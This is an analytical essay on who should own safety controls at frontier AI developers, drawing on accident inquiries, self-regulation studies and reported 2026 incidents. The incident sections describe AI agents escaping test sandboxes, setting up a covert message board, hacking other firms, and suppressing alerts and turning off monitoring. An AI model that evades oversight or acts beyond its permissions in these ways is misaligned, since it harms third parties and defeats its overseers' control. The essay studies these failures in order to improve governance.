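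The Board's executive summary, which Spaceflight Now published, called for an independent technical authority with complete control over the shuttle's technical requirements and any waiver of them. It also called for an independent safety organisation with line authority, meaning the power to give orders, over all levels of safety oversight. The Board recommended these changes rather than telling shuttle managers to take more responsibility for safety. The journalist Graham Warwick quoted Board member Stephen Turcotte as saying that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins".

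### Texas City and the managers who had the job

BP's refinery at Texas City exploded on March 23, 2005, killing 15 people and injuring 180, according to the US Chemical Safety Board. The agency urged BP to commission an independent review, and BP formed and paid for an 11-member panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The panel studied safety management at BP's five US refineries but did not investigate the cause of the explosion, so its findings cannot prove that managers' failure to take responsibility for safety led to the deaths.

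Much of the report deals with the difference between personal safety, such as avoiding falls, and process safety, which means preventing leaks, fires and explosions. The panel said in a statement quoted by CBS News that BP had taken its improving injury rates as a sign that its process safety was acceptable too. The improvement was a real achievement, but executives learned almost nothing from the injury rates about the chance of an explosion.

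The findings on ownership differ from those in the other two cases. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) found that BP had given its refinery managers wide discretion without clearly defining what it expected of them on process safety, and had not shown that it held executives and line managers accountable for how well they did. No powerful safety department had taken process safety away from the refinery managers, but being in charge of the plant did not by itself make them look after it.

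Baker's panel wanted BP to strengthen accountability from executive management down to refinery supervisors, as quoted in Convenience Store News. It also recommended more effective support for line managers from process safety specialists. The panel did not trust line managers to check themselves, and it recommended better audits and an independent monitor who would report to the board every year for at least five years, according to Chemical Processing's *Panel blasts BP's safety practices*.

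### What accidents can prove

Investigators studied these organisations because something had gone badly wrong. Nobody held a comparable inquiry into an air force that had equally careless paperwork but no accident. Without such cases, no one can say whether paper compliance raises the chance of an accident, or by how much. If most large organisations have hazard logs that nobody reads, investigators will find unread logs after almost any disaster.

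The three inquiries also influenced one another. Haddon-Cave's review spends most of a chapter on the parallels with *Columbia*, as Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* notes, and its summary cites Texas City as a similar case. The similarities may well be real, but an investigator who already knows what went wrong at NASA is more likely to look for the same thing in the Ministry of Defence. The three reports are therefore weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

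Specialists disagree about how well safety cases work. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, objected that a sceptical paper by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson gave too much space to a single famous failure, the Nimrod, and that published North Sea data did not support one of her criticisms. On the other side, Sujan (2016) cites studies that found little evidence that safety cases work as a regulatory tool. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) reports good practice in many industries but many more cases of ineffective use, though this is an informed impression rather than a count.

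Accident reports are much better evidence that an arrangement is insufficient. The Nimrod had a safety case, a responsible project team and an independent adviser, and both the team and the adviser signed off an analysis with 40 per cent of its hazards open. This example alone shows that signatures from two organisations do not guarantee that anyone has read the document carefully. The Baker report adds a little more evidence, because the panel found "material deficiencies" at Texas City, where the explosion happened, and at the four other BP refineries it examined. Since all five belonged to BP, the findings are little help in comparing the company with its competitors.

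Rae, Provan and colleagues (2020) argue in *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science* that their field has stagnated for lack of empirical progress, and that researchers should study work instead of accidents. For a frontier developer, that would mean observing how engineers handle a broken monitor in their routine work.

### Comparisons across many firms

Larger studies avoid the problem of starting from disasters, but they measure something less directly related to the question. The best known is about Responsible Care, a programme of environmental and safety codes that the US chemical industry's trade association started in 1989 because the public had come to distrust the industry (Lenox, 2004, in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*). Members promised to follow the codes, but the programme had no explicit sanctions for those that didn't.

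King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical firms from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions that plants had to report to the federal government and adjusting for each plant's size and line of business. Members improved more slowly than non-members, although they should have improved faster if the promises had changed the work. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

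This finding should worry anyone who relies on voluntary safety frameworks, but it does not come from an experiment. Firms chose whether to join the programme, and those that joined may have differed from the rest in ways that the adjustments missed. Lenox told Duke University's student newspaper that the whole industry had been getting cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and greater efficiency (Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). If the same pressure pushed non-members to improve, comparing the two groups would understate what the programme achieved. In the same article, an industry representative replied that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included third-party verification. King later advised, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, that effective programmes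 discipline their members through outside pressure, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance.

Companies' promises to police themselves do sometimes change their behaviour. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied such promises using data on US industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. This complicates the lesson from Responsible Care, since close inspection seems to help while a direct threat may lead a company to make a promise only to satisfy the regulator.

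Short and Toffel also found that facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep their promises. Self-regulation is therefore least effective at the facilities it could improve most, and Short and Toffel concluded that it cannot replace enforcement.

A certificate can also hide large differences in practice. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, studied firms in China certified under ISO standards for managing matters such as quality. The firms chose how far to comply, based partly on how closely customers monitored them and what penalties they expected. Of these studies, this one comes closest to directly measuring compliance that exists only on paper.

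Evidence on formal safety management systems is more encouraging, though thin. Robson, Clarke and colleagues (2007), in *Effectiveness of occupational health and safety management system interventions*, searched eight databases and found 13 studies good enough to use, only one of them of high quality. The results were mostly favourable, with some studies finding no effect and none finding harm, which is a reason not to dismiss formal systems as ritual. Robson and colleagues still declined to recommend for or against such systems, because the studies were few and weak and examined very different systems. The Centre for Reviews and Dissemination, which appraised medical reviews, checked the work and judged this caution appropriate.

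More recent research has not clearly resolved this. RAND Europe found 2,147 separate reviews of workplace safety research for Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Occupational safety and health interventions* (2025), but only 53 met its criteria, and the underlying studies used very different methods. None of the comparisons described here distinguishes organisations whose line managers own safety controls from those that leave the controls to a specialist team. The argument for line ownership therefore rests on case studies and a plausible mechanism.

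### Doing and checking

The *Columbia* findings count against putting line managers in charge of safety. A manager whose success depends on the launch date has a reason to see a marginal risk as acceptable, and may sincerely believe that it is. Putting that manager in charge of a safeguard could give control of it to the person most tempted to weaken it. On this view, a frontier developer should move authority over safety from its training and product managers to people who gain nothing from an early release.

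The Board makes a good case for taking the power to set rules and grant exceptions away from the shuttle programme. But even if an independent authority refuses to waive a limit on foam loss, engineers inside the programme still have to build a tank that meets the limit, with time and money that the programme's managers control.

A safety framework can fail if nobody does the safety work or if nobody checks it. The Three Lines Model already gives these jobs to different people. The head of the training run is responsible for keeping the monitoring check working, while others set the standard and sample the logs. The Board's advice would go further by having someone with no stake in the launch date decide on exceptions, rather than only question them.

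If the head of the run is not responsible for safety, a strong safety team can block launches but cannot repair the software. The team will either stop work constantly or, more likely, start granting waivers. If the head of the run is responsible but nobody independent is checking, they will fix the faults that are easy to fix and find reasons to accept the rest.

The two jobs can also interfere with each other. People who are independent of a project often know less about it. The engineers at the Nimrod's base, for example, would have known more than an adviser who had not read the reports. A safety team can gain that knowledge by helping to build the monitoring system, but it will then be less inclined to find fault with the system. A manager who trusts the checker may also stop looking for problems. Neither the accident reports nor the statistical studies show what the right balance is.

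Frontier developers' published arrangements are open to both problems. Like NASA's safety staff, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can object to a launch but cannot hold it up on its own. None of the six developers publicly names a line manager as the owner of a particular safeguard, so outsiders cannot tell whether managers there have clearer duties than BP's refinery managers had.

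## What do the incidents of 2026 show about who was responsible for safeguards?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed in 2026 that their AI models had broken into other organisations' systems. The disclosures partly show how developers divide responsibility for safeguards in practice. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs weeks before the company's models attacked another firm, but the tests continued. Anthropic took eleven months to notice that it wasn't filtering some conversations for dangerous requests. Both companies failed at management as well as technology, but it is much less clear that they failed because line managers left safety to a separate team.

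### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could hack. It ran the models as agents, which use software tools to work through a task on their own. OpenAI left off many of the safeguards it uses for customers so that it could measure the models' full ability. Some agents escaped the test environment and, between July 11 and July 13, broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

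The main safeguard was isolation. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, each agent should have worked in a sandbox without internet access, and agents on separate tasks should have had no contact with one another. But OpenAI let the agents install software through a shared internal service, which they misused to exchange messages and get online.

OpenAI also had automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works) and flag signs of misbehaviour. The company already used them on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on the evaluations in question, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Detection therefore depended on the security team's ordinary alerts and on whatever employees happened to see and report.

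The first signs came in late May, when an internal team observed an agent using the improvised message board and some internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. OpenAI does not identify the team or the people the team told.

On June 27 a security tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using an internal service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run.

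The agents' activity then overloaded the service, which went down late on July 4. Responders investigated the next day and found that an intruder had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement. OpenAI restarted the cyber evaluations on July 7, and by the next day the agents were back online and had set up a new message board.

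OpenAI says that on July 5 the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. But it also says that on June 27, eight days earlier, responders linked the activity to a message board. Either the finding did not reach the on-call staff's leaders, or OpenAI described the June alert using knowledge it gained later. If the first explanation is right, OpenAI had the information it needed and, in COSO's terms, the failure was one of communication.

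Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests (KQED). Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly on July 16 and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

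OpenAI's security tool raised another alert shortly after noon UTC on July 19. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later. On July 20, almost eight weeks after the first unauthorised internet access, they found evidence linking the runs to Hugging Face. A company needs a reliable list of what it is running to be sure that it has shut everything down. OpenAI reported on July 23 that it had shut down all work involving the family of models mainly responsible, but on July 29 it found one more version still running.

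### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now accepts that weaknesses in how it escalated and responded to early warnings contributed to the attack. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company had missed several signs and failed to act on them.

The most important change is that staff who are unsure about one of the most severe alerts should now pause the activity. On June 27 the on-call staff saw no need to stop the run, so it continued. Under the new rule, these alerts page staff at any hour, and those staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody responds.

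OpenAI also required chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, uses tools. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident, and the next incident may differ.

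OpenAI has promised clearer rules on which teams must respond to misbehaving models, who can stop a run, and who can approve restarting it. These promises are the best evidence that responsibility was unclear before, although companies also restate good rules after an accident. OpenAI has not named the person who was responsible for isolating the tests or the person who approved the restart on July 7. The technical report mentions OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee as part of the process for reviewing the investigation and the remedies, but it does not describe anyone warning either body in May or June.

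Outside investigators can't fill these gaps. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what the agents did. The three investigators, two from METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. But their assignment did not cover the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies.

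OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They also acknowledged that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in had affected some of their judgement calls. One commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted access like that of US transport accident investigators.

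The security company CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's key findings, but as an expert OpenAI had retained to assist its outside lawyers. The public account of who knew what, and when, therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

### What California alleges

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, challenged that account in court on November 16, 2026, when he sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance. The state makes the allegations in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* "based on information and belief", which means that it has not yet proved them.

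California alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and that it failed to comply with its own internal policies. The second allegation matters more for internal control. OpenAI describes an attack that exposed gaps in its safeguards, but if California can prove that staff broke rules already in force, at least some of the safeguards failed because nobody carried them out.

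The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran and how serious each case was. An agent that briefly opened a forbidden website might count the same as the attack on Hugging Face. But even minor cases could together amount to a material weakness, so somebody at OpenAI should have been reviewing them all together.

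The complaint also lists unauthorised access to foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information. California accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation and, according to NPR, of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. Bonta served the company with a subpoena in September, and his office says OpenAI has left detailed questions unanswered (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*). If employees feared speaking up, that would help explain why a sighting in late May had so little effect, though OpenAI has not offered that explanation.

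The complaint also refers to OpenAI's own report, from early October, that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and turn off monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A monitor has a design fault if the agent it monitors can switch it off, however diligently staff respond to its alerts.

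OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the company's published reports, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying agents that act against instructions, and said OpenAI would keep working constructively with the attorney general's office. In the statements quoted by NPR, the Associated Press and CBS News, he did not answer the allegation that the company broke its own policies.

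The two sides also differ on how OpenAI found out. According to the complaint, OpenAI claimed it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to the technical report, OpenAI's own alert on July 19 came first, and OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials. In both accounts, OpenAI did not realise that its agents had attacked another company until a week after the attack ended.

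### Anthropic's tests and the outside partner

Anthropic began reviewing the transcripts of its own evaluations on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and found that its models had also attacked real organisations during tests. The earliest incident, in April, had gone unnoticed for roughly three months, according to a letter to Anthropic published by US Representative Casar's office.

The safeguard that failed was the boundary between the test and the outside world. In a hacking test, the targets should be imitations, but these tests were misconfigured, and the models could reach real systems. In one case, a model called Mythos 5 correctly worked out that publishing malicious software would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, but it then wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation.

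According to the letter, nothing in Anthropic's response suggests its own systems would ever have caught these incidents. That is a fair criticism of the monitoring, because Anthropic had kept the transcripts but searched them only after a competitor's embarrassment. The search, when it came, was very large. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports four incidents, including one in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company's website in four separate runs. Anthropic says it has notified everyone affected.

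The same outside partner had built the evaluations in all four cases. The Next Web therefore describes the incidents as a problem in the evaluation supply chain, and cites its earlier reporting that one vendor had links to breaches at three AI labs. On August 6, Meta announced that one of its models had got onto the internet and hacked another company (SHOOTonline's *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026)). The Next Web says this also happened during a safety test.

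A common partner may be weaker evidence of responsibility than it seems. If one firm builds most of the industry's difficult hacking tests, most accidents in such tests will involve that firm, even if it is more careful than its rivals. A fair comparison would require knowing how many tests other firms ran without trouble.

Using a partner also makes it harder to settle who is responsible for safeguards. The partner builds the test environment and knows how it connects to other systems. The developer supplies the model, decides to remove its safeguards, and knows better than anyone what the model might try. Each can reasonably expect the other to check the test environment's boundary. Anthropic now requires partners to meet certain conditions before they run unreleased models without safeguards, so the developer has something to check before a test begins. In its August 31 post, *Improving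 our alignment and security efforts*, the company also announced that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training environments.

### Eleven months without a filter

Anthropic relies on classifiers to block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Its second Risk Report, published on August 14, says that from May 2025 to April 2026 these classifiers did not run on conversations with contractors who gave feedback on the company's models. About 133 million exchanges went unfiltered, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

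For eleven months, Anthropic did not notice that a large stream of traffic was going unfiltered, which broke its promise to maintain the filters. It could probably have found the problem without new technology, by comparing the number of conversations with the number of filter results. The figure does not show that any contractor tried to build a weapon, and an unfiltered conversation is not necessarily dangerous.

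The gap also affected what Anthropic told the public. Anthropic had rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons while believing that its filters were running everywhere they should. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, says the company revised that rating for the worse after finding the gap. Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve these assessments, but they depend on the information they receive, and nobody had checked that the filters were running everywhere they should.

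Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing this. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi welcomed how much new and sometimes alarming information the company disclosed voluntarily. Its openness also makes comparisons between developers unreliable, because a company that looks for its failures and publishes them will seem worse than one that does neither.

### Four kinds of failure

The table sorts the failures by type. "Poor design" includes safeguards that a developer needed but did not have. "Not public" means the companies' published accounts do not identify the owner.

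| Type | What failed | Who was responsible | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor design | OpenAI's test environment let agents get online through a shared service | Not public | Almost eight weeks from first internet access to the shutdown |
| Poor design | OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors did not cover the ExploitGym evaluations | Not public | Until OpenAI extended them after the attack |
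| Control not operated | Anthropic's weapons filters did not run on contractors' conversations | Not public | Eleven months |
| No clear owner | Anthropic's models reached real systems during a partner's tests | Shared between Anthropic and the partner; the division is not public | About three months for the earliest case |
| No clear owner | OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations two days after finding a serious compromise | Not public | Agents were online again within a day |
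| Late escalation | OpenAI's leaders did not learn what an internal team had seen in late May | The team and the people it told are not public | About six weeks before the attack |
| Late escalation | OpenAI let a run continue after the alert of June 27 | On-call response staff | Two weeks before the attack |

Some of these labels are debatable. If an internal rule at OpenAI already required monitoring on every evaluation, the missing monitors would be a control that nobody operated, and California's allegation about internal policies would be stronger. The two entries under "no clear owner" are the least certain, because an owner may exist whom the company has not named. The table omits Meta's case because knowing only that a breach occurred is not enough to classify it.

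### Was separated ownership the cause?

Divided responsibility would be the cause of the incidents if the managers who ran the tests had treated containment as someone else's job. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has described what those managers thought their job was, which would be the most direct evidence.

There is better evidence that knowledge at OpenAI was spread across several teams. OpenAI concluded that the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents, and that recognising it could require people from alignment, safety, security and post-training (the later stages of a model's training). On July 5 the security team treated the problem as a break-in and fixed the routes the intruder had used. Someone who also knew about the sighting in May might have realised that the agents would look for another route. Because the knowledge was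 split between specialists, putting a line manager in charge would help only if those specialists told the manager what they had seen.

The risk in these incidents also came from safety testers, not, as in the usual story, from a product manager racing towards a launch over the objections of a weak safety team. ExploitGym was part of OpenAI's safety work, because the company uses such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs. Anthropic's incidents occurred in evaluations too. Because the testers were creating the risk, the Three Lines Model puts them in the first line, and they needed somebody independent to check on them. A developer that regards its evaluators only as checkers could easily overlook this.

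Technical difficulty explains part of what happened. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, and the agents got out by combining flaws that nobody had known about, so no manager could have ordered repairs. However, OpenAI had also chosen to give many agents the same credentials, and one flaw that agents exploited inside its systems on July 19 was already public. Technical difficulty is also a much weaker explanation for why the tests were still running in July than for the first escape in May.

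California's preferred explanation is haste. Bonta blames an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. Restarting the evaluations two days after finding an administrator-level compromise does look hurried. But the public timeline contains no deadline or instruction from an executive, and the staff may have believed that they had fixed the problem. Haste may also explain why someone forgot to turn on a filter, but it is hard to see how haste alone could have kept it off for eleven months.

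Missing tools explain only part of what went wrong. OpenAI had chain-of-thought monitors but did not apply them to these tests, and Anthropic had the transcripts but did not search them. OpenAI did lack some useful tools. It is only now building a way to find and halt a given type of evaluation across the whole company, which may help explain the hours it needed on July 19. Better tools would not have changed the decision on June 27, when the staff had already found the right run and advised against stopping it.

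The decision to let the run continue is the hardest one to explain by the lack of a named control owner. The on-call staff were responsible for responding, and they did, but they had no rule saying that agents' use of a forbidden channel was reason enough to stop. A named owner with the same idea of what counted as serious would probably have let the run continue too.

Anthropic's filters are a better case for the ownership argument. The filters already existed, the company had promised to maintain them, and a routine check would probably have found the gap in their coverage. An owner required to confirm every month that the filters covered all traffic would have had about ten chances to notice it. Even here, the published facts don't rule out that somebody had this duty and neglected it.

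Like the older accident reports, these cases come only from organisations with known failures. OpenAI and Anthropic assign formal decision rights differently, yet both missed an escape for weeks or months, which suggests that how they assign those rights does not explain the failures. Nobody has published a comparable search of transcripts at a developer that gives every safeguard a named owner. At OpenAI, such an owner could have prevented the attack only if they had heard about the sightings in May and had a clear rule for when to stop the tests.

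## How can a line manager own a safety control?

At a frontier developer, the head of a training run could own the check that denies tools to unmonitored models, just as they already own the run's schedule. The 2026 incidents suggest that naming an owner would achieve little unless that person also had the means to keep the check working.

### Dividing the work at a developer

Schuett proposed a way for AI companies to use the Three Lines Model, in which the first line does the work and manages its risks. At a research lab, the lowest level of responsibility would lie with research leads, the senior researchers in charge of individual projects. At a large technology company, it would lie with the managers who develop individual AI products. Above them would be the managers of wider research or product areas, and then one executive, such as the chief technology officer. Schuett generally advises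 against splitting responsibility between two or more executives, because that can dilute it.

Line managers find, estimate and reduce the risks of their own projects, and report to the board on how well they are doing. A second line, led by a chief risk officer, supplies expertise the managers lack. It drafts policies, trains staff, and checks whether the managers' precautions work.

Schuett places a company's lawyers in the first line if they are responsible for making sure the company complies with the law, and in the second if they only advise. By the same test, safety engineers who build and run the monitoring system are doing first-line work on it, whatever their department is called, and somebody else has to challenge that work.

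Sources differ on where safety researchers belong. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) allows technical safety and security teams to sit in the second line, beside the risk managers. Schuett would usually not give technical safety teams second-line duties, because they rarely see managing risk as their job. He was writing in 2022, before developers' frameworks gave such teams a formal part in decisions about risk. Safety researchers are among the few people at a frontier developer who would know enough to question a monitoring system, so it makes sense to have them do so, provided they did not build the system.

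*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) also recommends naming the people responsible, but at a higher level. Its "risk owner" is a senior manager personally responsible for one risk, such as cyberattacks that use the company's models. That manager might depend on a dozen controls, including the check on tool access, and each would still need a control owner closer to the work.

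Campos and colleagues also want a chief risk officer who is accountable for the risk management process but doesn't own any risks or decide whether to accept them. They fear that without such an adviser, senior managers will give in to deadline pressure. The company would keep a register listing each risk with its owner, its level before and after safeguards, the measurements used to track it, and a plan with dates and resources.

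For the check on tool access, these proposals divide responsibility roughly as follows. The head of the training run makes sure the check works at every launch, pays for its upkeep, reports any gap and stops the affected work. The safety team defines what counts as monitored and how quickly the head of the run must close a gap. It also reads the records itself and disputes the manager's account when the records don't match it. Internal audit later examines the work of both and reports to the board, an arrangement that *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) explores for AI developers.

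The head of the run should not redefine "monitored" or grant themselves an exception. The safety team should not accept a risk on that manager's behalf or vouch for a check it helped to build. For granting exceptions at a frontier developer, an authority independent of the programme, as the *Columbia* investigators recommended, would be better than the manager's own boss, who usually shares the manager's deadline.

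### A worked example

In this hypothetical example with invented numbers, a developer has promised that no model past its cyber threshold will use tools unless a monitoring system is recording it. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, the developer is running 400 workloads, each a job in which such a model uses tools. A software update changes where the records go, and 40 of the workloads stop sending any. Nobody intended this, and the models keep working as usual.

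Two firms in this position might assign the check differently. In one, the safety team holds the framework document and checks the monitoring every Friday morning. In the other, the head of the run owns the check and has had engineers write a program that compares the workloads running with those sending records every 15 minutes. The program withdraws the tools from any workload that is running but not sending records. In both firms, the repair takes six hours, during which the 40 workloads do no useful work.

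| | The safety team holds the document | The run's manager owns the control |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the gap | The safety team, on Friday at 9 a.m. | The manager and the safety team, within 15 minutes |
| Who can stop the work | An executive, who decides the following Monday at 9 a.m. | The program stops it automatically, and the manager cannot override it |
| What evidence the firm keeps | Friday's coverage figure and some emails | A timed list of the 40 workloads, the alert, the repair and the safety team's retest |
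| Who pays for the delay | The run loses six hours, and its manager blames the safety team | The run loses six hours from a reserve in the manager's own plan |
| Unmonitored use | 6,720 workload-hours | At most 10 workload-hours |

The larger figure is 40 workloads multiplied by the 168 hours in a week, and the smaller one is 40 workloads multiplied by a quarter of an hour. The second firm should still record a breach for those 10 hours, because the promise allows no unmonitored use.

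Most of the difference comes from the automatic comparison and the automatic stop, and the first firm could have had both. Ownership affects whether anyone builds them. In the first firm, the safety team wants them, but the engineers who could build them work for the head of the run.

Friday's check could also miss the problem. The safety team will find that 90 per cent of workloads are sending records. If the company's monthly summary shows anything above 85 per cent in green, the chief executive will see no cause for concern. If the team instead inspects 10 workloads at random, it has about a one in three chance of picking none of the 40.

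The delay has little effect in this case. Forty workloads lose six hours each, a total of 240 of the week's 67,200 workload-hours, or about 0.4 per cent. But if the other 360 workloads have to wait for results from the 40, the whole run stops for six hours and the loss rises to 2,400 workload-hours, or about 3.6 per cent. The manager would then be much more tempted to restore the tools first and the records later, which is a good reason to let the program do the stopping.

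### Authority, budget and a rule for stopping

The head of the run in the second firm could tell engineers to write the comparison program, whereas a junior owner would have had to ask them. Authority is not enough, however, because monitoring uses computing capacity that the manager would like for training. The company can reduce the temptation to take capacity from monitoring by reserving some that the manager can use only for that purpose.

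An owner also needs to know in advance what will make them stop. Campos and colleagues suggest pairing two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator measures danger, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work. When the risk indicator reaches a set level, the control indicator must reach a matching level. If the developer can't achieve that, it pauses development until it can.

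In their fictional example, a model that solves 60 per cent of the tasks in Cybench, a hacking benchmark, may be developed only under a specified level of security, which is meant to keep the yearly risk of serious economic damage below 1 per cent. They admit that linking test scores to risks in this way is still difficult. The check on tool access is much easier to handle, because its control indicator is the share of workloads sending records, which must be 100 per cent.

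COSO suggests that organisations will increasingly judge AI systems by acceptable ranges on several measures, because a single pass-or-fail test suits these systems badly. Acceptable ranges are sensible for a monitor's accuracy, since it will always miss some misbehaviour. It would be a mistake to tolerate gaps in coverage in the same way, because they are ordinary faults that engineers can find and repair.

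Campos and colleagues would do most of this preparation at the planning stage, before the final training run begins. Safeguards can take a long time to build, and a manager who writes a stop rule months before a launch faces less pressure to make it lenient. The rule also needs protection from later edits. In one of COSO's examples, an AI agent posts entries in a company's accounts only when its confidence in a match is high enough, and several people must approve any change to the required confidence. A developer could require the same approval for changes to its stop rules, so that a manager in a hurry can't quietly change 100 per cent to 90.

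### Pay, promotion and a single name

Banks have already tried making staff responsible for controlling their own risks while paying them mainly for financial results, as Arndorfer and Minto (2015) describe in *The “four lines of defence model” for financial institutions*. UBS, for example, expanded its trading in US mortgage securities without adequate controls. Reports to senior managers understated the size of the positions, and the losses almost destroyed the bank.

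Arndorfer and Minto suggest keeping bonuses small and requiring staff to meet a control objective before they receive any bonus. For example, the head of a training run could receive no bonus for finishing early unless the monitoring check had worked throughout.

An objective like that would also give the manager a reason to hide gaps. Campos and colleagues warn that when managers at each level gain from passing on good news, very little bad news reaches the top. A better objective would be to report every gap and close it on time, with someone else confirming the figures. A manager who found and fixed three gaps would then keep the bonus, while one who reported none would lose it if the safety team found a gap in the records.

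Some failures come to light only after the company has paid the manager's bonus. The UK Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards' *Changing banking for good* (2013) recommended deferring much more of senior bankers' pay, in some cases for up to ten years, so that banks could cancel it if misconduct emerged. Ten years is a very long time at an AI developer, but a two-year deferral would outlast a fault like the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's weapons filters.

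Promotion may matter as much as pay. COSO wants performance objectives to cover safety and respect for controls as well as how widely staff adopt AI, with clear consequences for negligent oversight. Arndorfer and Minto leave open the harder question of how a bank should pay a trader who meets every control objective but brings in no revenue. The equivalent at a developer is a careful manager whose training run finishes last. If such managers never get promoted, their colleagues will conclude that being careful doesn't help their careers, even if the bonus rules reward it.

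The Parliamentary Commission also explains why one person should own a control rather than several. Bank executives had avoided blame by claiming ignorance or by saying that everyone had been party to the decision, which the Commission called "the Murder on the Orient Express defence". It wanted banks to assign each key responsibility to one senior person, who would keep it even after delegating the work or taking the decision in a group. The head of a training run could therefore ask an engineer to run the check day to day, and name a deputy for weekends, but would still be accountable for it.

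### Escalation with time limits

UBS's internal auditors reviewed the trading desk that handled its mortgage derivatives and found weaknesses in its controls. But they took several months to finalise their report, by which time it was much less useful, and nothing forced them to tell senior managers about the weaknesses sooner.

Campos and colleagues call for a clear process for making urgent decisions when a risk changes, and COSO wants organisations to define who must hear about an incident and how quickly. A developer could, for example, give the control owner four hours to repair a gap before it must be reported to the head of research, and 24 hours before it goes to a board committee. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for severe alerts follows a similar principle.

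The most important part of such a rule is what happens when nobody answers. If the tools stay on until someone senior replies, a slow reply has the same effect as a waiver. Keeping them off until then gives the manager who wants them back a strong reason to find the right person quickly.

### Objections from banking

Most of the experience with the three lines of defence comes from banks, and much of it is discouraging. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that the model had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security". It found that responsibilities had blurred, that staff in risk, compliance and internal audit lacked the status to challenge the people who made the money, and that much of the system had become box-ticking.

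Under the division of work described above, the safety team sets the standard and someone independent decides on exceptions, so the line manager doesn't judge whether the safeguards are good enough. This addresses the objection, familiar from the *Columbia* findings, that line managers have a conflict of interest.

The manager still has plenty of discretion. They can give the monitoring work to their weakest engineer, or dismiss alerts as false too readily. Pay conditions and independent access to the records would reduce this problem but not remove it. Moving the control to a safety team wouldn't remove it either, because the manager would still run the engineers.

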